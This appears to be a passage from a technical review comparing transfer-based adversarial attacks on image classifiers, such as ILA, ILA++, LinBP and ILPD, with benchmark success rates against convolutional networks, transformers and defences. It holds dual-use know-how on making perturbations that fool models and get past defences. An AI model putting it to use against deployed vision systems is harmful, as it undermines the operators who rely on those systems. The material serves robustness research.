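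Refinement achieved almost nothing for one targeted attack. In a 2020 paper on linear backpropagation, Guo and colleagues used a version of PGD with random changes at every step to aim for a chosen label. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, other networks gave the chosen label 0.23% of the time before refinement and 0.47% after it. On ResNet-50 itself, targeted success fell from 100% to 27.98%.

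In their CIFAR-10 experiments at the same budget, targeted PGD images from VGG-19 succeeded on other networks 63.85% of the time, and those from ResNet-18 60.82%. ILA raised the first figure by 24 points, to 88.18%, and lowered the second by 14, to 46.67%. At 8/255, ILA improved the ResNet-18 attack too, by 3.4 points, so it doesn't always harm attacks from that network. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but since the two baselines were nearly equal in strength, the gain can't be predicted from the baseline's success rate alone.

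### Stronger baselines

The 2019 multi-fool guide required access to the victim models, but LinBP needs only the source model. LinBP ignores the upper ReLUs in the backward pass. In a residual network, this alone would send too much of the gradient through the convolutions and too little through the skip connections, so LinBP scales the convolutional part of the gradient back to the length it would have if the ReLUs were kept.

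Huang and Kong (2022), in *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients*, propose TAIG, which replaces the gradient with a sum of gradients at about thirty points on a path to the current image. TAIG-S follows a straight line from a black image, so it averages over copies of the image at different brightness levels. TAIG-R follows a random zigzag path, which also adds noise.

Both papers used ResNet-50 as the source and the same five victim architectures, though not the same images. The table gives average success rates in percent at a budget of 0.03, with plain ILA as the refinement.

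| Baseline | Study | Alone | With ILA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 300 steps | Guo and colleagues | 22.18 | 40.98 | 18.80 |
| LinBP, 300 steps | Guo and colleagues | 46.24 | 54.17 | 7.93 |
| TAIG-S, 20 steps | Huang and Kong | 31.72 | 53.70 | 21.98 |
| TAIG-R, 20 steps | Huang and Kong | 52.82 | 61.00 | 8.18 |

Unlike momentum, LinBP improves both the baseline and the guide. Its guide led to a success rate 13.2 points higher than I-FGSM's guide did. Here too, refinement narrowed the gap between attacks, cutting LinBP's lead over TAIG-S from 14.5 points to half a point.

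An attacker could reach about the same level with much less computation. In Li and colleagues' 2020 results, ILA++ with ten steps of I-FGSM averages 53.88% on these five architectures. TAIG-R leads to a clearly better result, but its 20 steps need about 600 gradient computations, six times as many as the refinement stage.

Refinement may add nothing to a strong enough baseline. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, combined ILA++ with I-FGSM and with a stronger attack that uses momentum and four kinds of random change to the image. At 8/255, averaged over ten source models, ILA++ lowered the victims' accuracy from 91.58% to 79.85% with I-FGSM, but only from 42.42% to 41.50% with the stronger attack. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, the stronger attack did better without refinement. The victims' accuracy was 55.46% under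 the attack alone, 59.67% with ILA added and 60.64% with ILA++ added.

### When to stop the baseline

In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, ILA succeeded most often after about ten steps of the baseline attack, I-FGSM, although running I-FGSM for more steps made its own images transfer better. ILA++ followed the same pattern, whether or not the researchers scaled the feature perturbations to equal length.

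The result for I-FGSM alone seems to conflict with that of Dong and colleagues, who found that transfer declined as the number of steps rose from one to ten. Step size may explain the difference. With fixed steps of 1/255, a pixel value takes eight steps to reach the limit of 7.65/255, so the first few additional steps also enlarge the perturbation.

Comparing ImageNet results from three papers that used different numbers of baseline steps gives a rough check. The table gives ILA's average percentage success rate on the five shared victim architectures, with I-FGSM on ResNet-50 as the baseline. The number of baseline steps is in brackets, and the refinement stage always ran for 100 steps.

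| Budget | Li and colleagues | Huang and Kong | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 49.76 (10) | 45.04 (20) | 40.98 (300) |
| 0.05 | 74.67 (10) | 67.03 (50) | 67.76 (300) |
| 0.1 | 93.21 (10) | 91.36 (100) | 93.16 (300) |

At 0.03, the ten-step guide is almost nine points ahead of the 300-step guide. I-FGSM alone had nearly the same average in those two papers, 21.64% and 22.18%, so the victim models were about equally hard to fool. The papers used different images and perhaps different layers, which could account for some of the gap. At 0.1, the two guides do about equally well, even though ten steps of 1/255 use less than half of that budget.

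Too few steps are also a problem. Guo and colleagues tried one step of FGSM followed by one step of ILA. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-19 as the source and a budget of 0.03, this raised the average success rate from 35.63% to 50.68%. On ImageNet, however, it lowered the rate from 26.24% to 24.36%.

Li and colleagues give two reasons for stopping early. One is overfitting to the source model. The other, which applies only to ILA++, is that late images are highly correlated and so add little information to the regression.

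The results for plain ILA help to separate the two explanations. ILA uses only the last image, so correlation between images cannot affect it, yet its guides get worse after about ten steps. The cause must be something about the direction of the late images, and overfitting is the obvious candidate.

Correlation could still do additional harm in ILA++, because near-duplicates outweigh the early images in the loss-weighted sum that Li and colleagues used in this experiment. If the loss never falls during a run of 100 steps and the feature perturbations have equal length, the last 90 images receive at least 90% of the weight. This is harmful only if the late direction is worse than the early one, so the second explanation depends on the first. Correlation probably doesn't make the regression unstable, since the sum is the infinite-penalty limit and needs no matrix inverse. A guide built from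 ten images spread evenly over the 100 steps would test the effect of correlation more directly.

### Pooled and repeated runs

If the late steps of a run add little, the attacker can collect more varied data from several short runs. Li and colleagues pooled ten steps of I-FGSM with ten of PGD and fitted one guide to all twenty. At a budget of 0.03, the average success rate was 62.82%, compared with 60.42% for I-FGSM steps alone and 60.79% for PGD steps alone. The improvement was modest, and TAP's steps alone did better, at 64.21%.

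In 2022 Guo and colleagues ran a single baseline attack, PGD, several times. PGD starts from a random point, so each run takes a different path. Ten runs of ten steps gave 100 rows for the regression. With support vector regression and a budget of 8/255, the average success rate was 66.14%, compared with 64.01% for one run of I-FGSM. Success rose with the number of runs for ridge and support vector regression, but ElasticNet's results were unstable.

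Part of this 2.1-point gain may come from using PGD in place of I-FGSM, though the 2020 comparison found a difference of only 0.4 points between the two. With 100 refinement steps, using ten runs instead of one nearly doubles the number of gradient computations, from 110 to 200. The small gain suggests that a lack of varied data is not the main weakness of a single short run.

LinBP produced the best results. Ten LinBP runs with ridge regression reached 72.16% at 8/255, compared with 52.74% for LinBP alone. This 19.4-point gain comes from both the refinement and the repeated runs. Ridge regression with one run of I-FGSM reached 63.38%, and the 8.8-point improvement over that result comes from both a stronger baseline and more runs.

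The stronger baseline probably accounts for more of the 8.8 points than the repetition does. The exact split can't be calculated from the tables, because Guo and colleagues plot success against the number of LinBP runs but tabulate only the result for ten. The PGD experiment suggests that repetition adds about two points. LinBP's contribution can be estimated roughly from plain ILA, whose success rate on the five shared architectures was 54.17% with a LinBP guide and 49.76% with a ten-step I-FGSM guide, a difference of 4.4 points. That may understate LinBP's value, because the LinBP guide came from 300 steps and a shorter run might have produced a better one.

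Ten LinBP runs with ridge regression reached 93.94% at a budget of 16/255 and 34.99% at 4/255, 5.4 and 4.4 points above ridge regression with one run of I-FGSM. The paper's text gives 94.83% and 53.99% instead, but its tables list those figures for ℓ2 budgets of 15 and 5.

ElasticNet did not meaningfully improve on the stronger baseline, LinBP. With the same ten LinBP runs at 8/255, it reached a success rate of 52.86%, practically the same as LinBP without refinement. With an ℓ2 budget of 10, it lowered LinBP's success rate from 76.97% to 70.30%, while ridge regression raised it to 85.07%.

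## How the methods compare under common tests

Results for ILA++ vary widely even between papers by the same researchers. Guo and colleagues measured an average success rate of 63.38% in 2022, at a budget of 8/255 and with a ResNet-50 as the source. In 2023, the same four researchers measured 46.99% in their ILPD paper and 28.20% in TA-Bench, their benchmark of more than 30 transfer attacks.

The choice of victims probably explains most of the difference. The 2022 test used ten convolutional networks. The ILPD paper used thirteen victims, including four vision transformers, and only two of the nine in TA-Bench, VGG-19 and Inception-v3, came from the older convolutional families. I-FGSM's average success rate also fell, from 27.46% in the 2022 test to 22.36% in the ILPD paper and 12.21% in TA-Bench. ILA++ succeeded 2.1 to 2.3 times as often as I-FGSM in all three tests, so its relative advantage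 varied much less than its success rate.

### What else differs between tests

Image preparation has a smaller effect. Many classifiers resize and crop an image first, but some studies skip this step when they test adversarial images. When Li and colleagues restored each victim's usual preparation in TA-Bench, average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. Wang and colleagues point out that some studies also test images with floating-point pixel values, which an attacker couldn't save exactly in an ordinary picture file.

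Giving one method more steps than another can reverse their ranking. In their 2020 paper on LinBP, Guo and colleagues compared it with ILA using FGSM. ILA needed a second step for refinement, while LinBP took only one. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 source and a budget of 0.03, ILA reached 50.68% and LinBP 49.15%, but LinBP reached 52.95% with two steps. LinBP also led by 3.5 points at a budget of 0.05 and by 4.8 points at 0.1.

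The time per step also differs between attacks. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on models whose internals are hidden, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) argue for comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of the number of steps. With a fixed amount of time, some attacks can run for more steps and succeed more often. ILA's refinement steps are relatively fast because they run only the layers up to layer l, whereas I-FGSM and ILPD run the whole network. Steps that average many gradients are slower. Li and colleagues found that simple baselines did better than TAIG and two other attacks that average gradients when all used the same image changes and the same number of gradient computations. TAIG's strength as a starting point for ILA may therefore come mostly from averaging.

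### The 2026 benchmark

In a February 2026 review, Wang and colleagues published the broadest common test so far. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a ResNet-50 source model and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Untargeted attacks ran for ten steps of 1.6/255. Attacks that change the objective, such as ILA, used MI-FGSM as their underlying method unless they had their own procedure.

The victims were the source model, three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The defences were an adversarially trained model and four methods that clean or randomize the image (HGD, randomized smoothing, NRP and DiffPure). The table gives success rates in percent.

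| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Four transformers, average | Five defences, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 12.3 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| ILA | 68.7 | 33.4 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| ILA++ | 63.6 | 21.7 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 25.8 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 31.2 | 31.9 |
| ILPD | 87.4 | 72.2 | 44.6 | 60.6 | 45.5 |
| P2FA | 97.9 | 84.0 | 43.7 | 69.5 | 48.8 |
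| BFA | 94.1 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 73.5 | 52.3 |

Several of the overall averages that Wang and colleagues report, including ILA's, don't match the scores for individual models, so it is safer to compare the individual scores.

ILA beats I-FGSM on every victim but has little or no advantage over MI-FGSM. It does better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and three of the transformers, and worse on Inception-v3, ViT and all five defences. ILA++, which Wang and colleagues call YAILA, beats MI-FGSM only on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2.

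Guo and colleagues, who invented ILA++, reported far higher scores than these. In their test at the same budget, ILA fooled the most resistant of the ten victim models 73.10% of the time, a higher rate than for any victim in the 2026 benchmark.

The number of refinement steps may account for some of the gap. Guo and colleagues used 100 steps, which they had found in the LinBP paper to work better than ILA's default of ten. Ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly the limit of 16/255, so if the benchmark used ten steps for refinement, any pixel value that reversed direction even once would have ended short of the limit. The trained networks probably differed too. I-FGSM also did worse in the benchmark, with 36.5% on VGG-16 and less on the other two convolutional victims, compared with an average of 48.35% in the 2022 test.

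ILPD is much stronger than ILA and ILA++, especially on transformers. The two attacks that beat it overall, P2FA and BFA (Blackbox Feature-driven Attack), also work on hidden layers. BFA weights the activations using intermediate images from an I-FGSM-style attack, much as ILA++ builds its guide from such images. BFA's results suggest that these images contain more useful information than ILA++ extracts, although BFA also uses a different objective.

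In the results on defended models, any wrong label counts as a success, including one that the model would have given to the clean image. On the adversarially trained model, I-FGSM scores 39.7%, ILA 40.0% and ILPD 43.8%, so the attacks probably did not cause most of these errors. The methods differ much more on HGD, where ILA++ succeeds 9.3% of the time, ILA 16.2%, ILPD 56.8% and BFA 78.0%.

Some attacks outside this group score even higher. OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fools ViT 90.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues advise against directly comparing different kinds of attack, partly because an attacker can often combine them. They also recommend that papers report how much computation an attack uses, since computing many gradients per step takes much more than computing one.

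The benchmark allowed 300 steps for targeted attacks. ILPD produced the chosen label for only 14.2% of images on the source model and at most 1.6% on any victim. The feature-space fine-tuning of Zeng, Chen and Peng (FFT) averaged 9.2% on the seven undefended victims, compared with 14.6% for the Logit attack by itself. Wang and colleagues' table therefore doesn't support their statement that FFT improves on standard logit-based objectives.

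FFT may have scored low because of its baseline attack rather than the refinement. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, a cross-entropy attack refined with FFT still did slightly worse than Logit alone, so a weaker starting attack could explain the benchmark's ranking even if the refinement helped.

### TA-Bench and the choice of source

TA-Bench is less independent, because all three inventors of ILA++ are among its four authors. The same four people also wrote the 2022 extension of ILA++ and the ILPD paper. However, TA-Bench doesn't include ILPD, and another group's attack came first in its main comparison of objectives.

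Li and colleagues used each of ten networks in turn as the source for attacks on the other nine. They chose 5,000 ImageNet images that all ten classified correctly, limited each perturbation to 8/255 and ran 100 steps of 1/255. They tuned each attack's settings on 500 other images, using the same ten networks. An attacker without access to the victim networks couldn't do this, but the overall conclusions also held on fifteen additional victim networks.

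The table gives the victims' remaining accuracy, in percent, with I-FGSM as the underlying method. The first four columns of numbers each cover one source, and the last gives the average over all ten sources.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | All ten sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 87.79 | 91.21 | 88.32 | 90.28 | 91.58 |
| LinBP | 75.84 | 86.66 | 89.05 | 91.74 | 90.87 |
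| ILA | 74.76 | 77.21 | 84.13 | 77.91 | 82.10 |
| FIA | **68.48** | **71.86** | 80.35 | 76.06 | 80.07 |
| ILA++ | 71.80 | 73.60 | 83.12 | 74.50 | 79.85 |
| NAA | 70.34 | 78.41 | **63.93** | **65.04** | **72.65** |

Among the attacks that worked with all ten sources, ILA++ ranked second and ILA fourth. ILA++ beat ILA by 0.4 to 3.6 points with every source, but it beat NAA only with VGG-19. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, NAA lowered the victims' accuracy by 19 points more than ILA++ did.

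If ResNet-50 had been the only source model, the six attacks would have ranked differently, with FIA first and NAA and ILA++ close behind. LinBP would have looked almost as good as ILA, although it barely improves on I-FGSM across all ten sources. LinBP depends on ReLUs, which many newer networks replace with smoother activation functions.

The ranking changes again with TA-Bench's stronger underlying attack, which combines momentum with four random image changes. This attack alone cut average accuracy to 42.42%, compared with 72.65% for NAA with I-FGSM. Adding NAA raised accuracy slightly, to 42.60%, and adding FIA raised it to 54.14%. Adding ILA++ lowered it by about a point, which moved ILA++ above NAA in the ranking.

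Even that small gain depended on the source model. ILA++ improved the attack by 3.6 to 4.4 points with VGG-19, Inception-v3 and EfficientNetV2-M, but slightly weakened it on average with the other seven. The choice of source model and image changes therefore matters more here than the choice between ILA and ILA++.

### The ILPD paper's comparison

In the ILPD paper, Li and colleagues compared twelve attacks on the same thirteen ImageNet victim models, with ResNet-50 as the source model. The table gives the success rates of six of the attacks, in percent, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

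| Attack | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B | BEiT-B | All 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 4.42 | 3.96 | 5.16 | 3.84 | 22.36 |
| LinBP | 7.70 | 5.82 | 8.90 | 7.98 | 41.15 |
| NAA | 9.92 | 8.42 | 11.56 | 11.36 | 46.36 |
| DI²-FGSM | 12.82 | 11.96 | 13.92 | 14.12 | 46.88 |
| ILA++ | 13.76 | 12.18 | 16.50 | 14.94 | 46.99 |
| ILPD | **20.42** | **21.52** | **26.88** | **25.12** | **57.06** |

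ILA++ was second, only 0.11 points ahead of DI²-FGSM, which has no refinement stage. DI²-FGSM was better on DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and two other convolutional networks, while ILA++ was better on the other nine victim models, with its largest lead, 8.4 points, on ResNet-152. On CIFAR-10, ILA++ beat DI²-FGSM more clearly, 58.94% to 53.48%.

Adversarial images from ResNet-50 transfer badly to transformers, which the overall averages don't show. ILA++ fooled the four transformers about three times as often as I-FGSM, but still only 12% to 17% of the time. ILPD had the highest success rate on all thirteen victims, but fooled the transformers no more than 27% of the time. The higher rates in the 2026 benchmark came with twice the budget.

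Li and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 images on four robust models. ILPD averaged 24.66%, NAA 20.53%, ILA++ 18.68%, DI²-FGSM 17.64% and I-FGSM 10.56%. Nearly all of ILPD's lead over ILA++ came from a robust EfficientNet (50.02% compared with 34.62%) and a robust Inception-v3 (25.30% compared with 18.22%). On a robust ResNet-50 and a robust DeiT-S, no attack beat I-FGSM by more than 2.4 points.

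ILPD also did better than I-FGSM against two other defences, although most of its images still failed. It fooled a ResNet-50 protected by randomized smoothing 12.90% of the time, compared with 7.20% for I-FGSM. After NRP had cleaned the images, the rates were 20.03% for ILPD and 9.39% for I-FGSM.

### Which rankings hold up

ILPD's lead over ILA++ is the best-supported difference between the newer methods. ILPD's inventors found it with ResNet-50 and four other source models, and a different group found it again in the 2026 benchmark, which used twice the perturbation budget and a tenth as many steps.

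ILA also outperforms I-FGSM with every source model in TA-Bench and on every victim model in the 2026 benchmark. This advantage doesn't extend to stronger alternatives. MI-FGSM roughly matches ILA in the 2026 benchmark, and adding even ILA++ to TA-Bench's combined attack brings almost no improvement.

It is less certain whether ILA++ is better than ILA. ILA++ did better in its inventors' papers and with all ten source models in TA-Bench, but it did worse against all twelve victim models in the 2026 benchmark, by 4.5 to 11.7 points on the undefended ones. Such a consistent reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The larger perturbation budget doesn't explain it either, because ILA++ still led narrowly when Guo and colleagues tested both methods at 16/255.

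The cause could be the layer, the baseline attack, the short refinement stage or an error in the reimplementation. Running the benchmark's code with 100 refinement steps and the layer that Guo and colleagues used would narrow this down. For now, ILA++'s small advantage seems to depend on the settings its inventors chose, while ILPD's much larger advantage does not.
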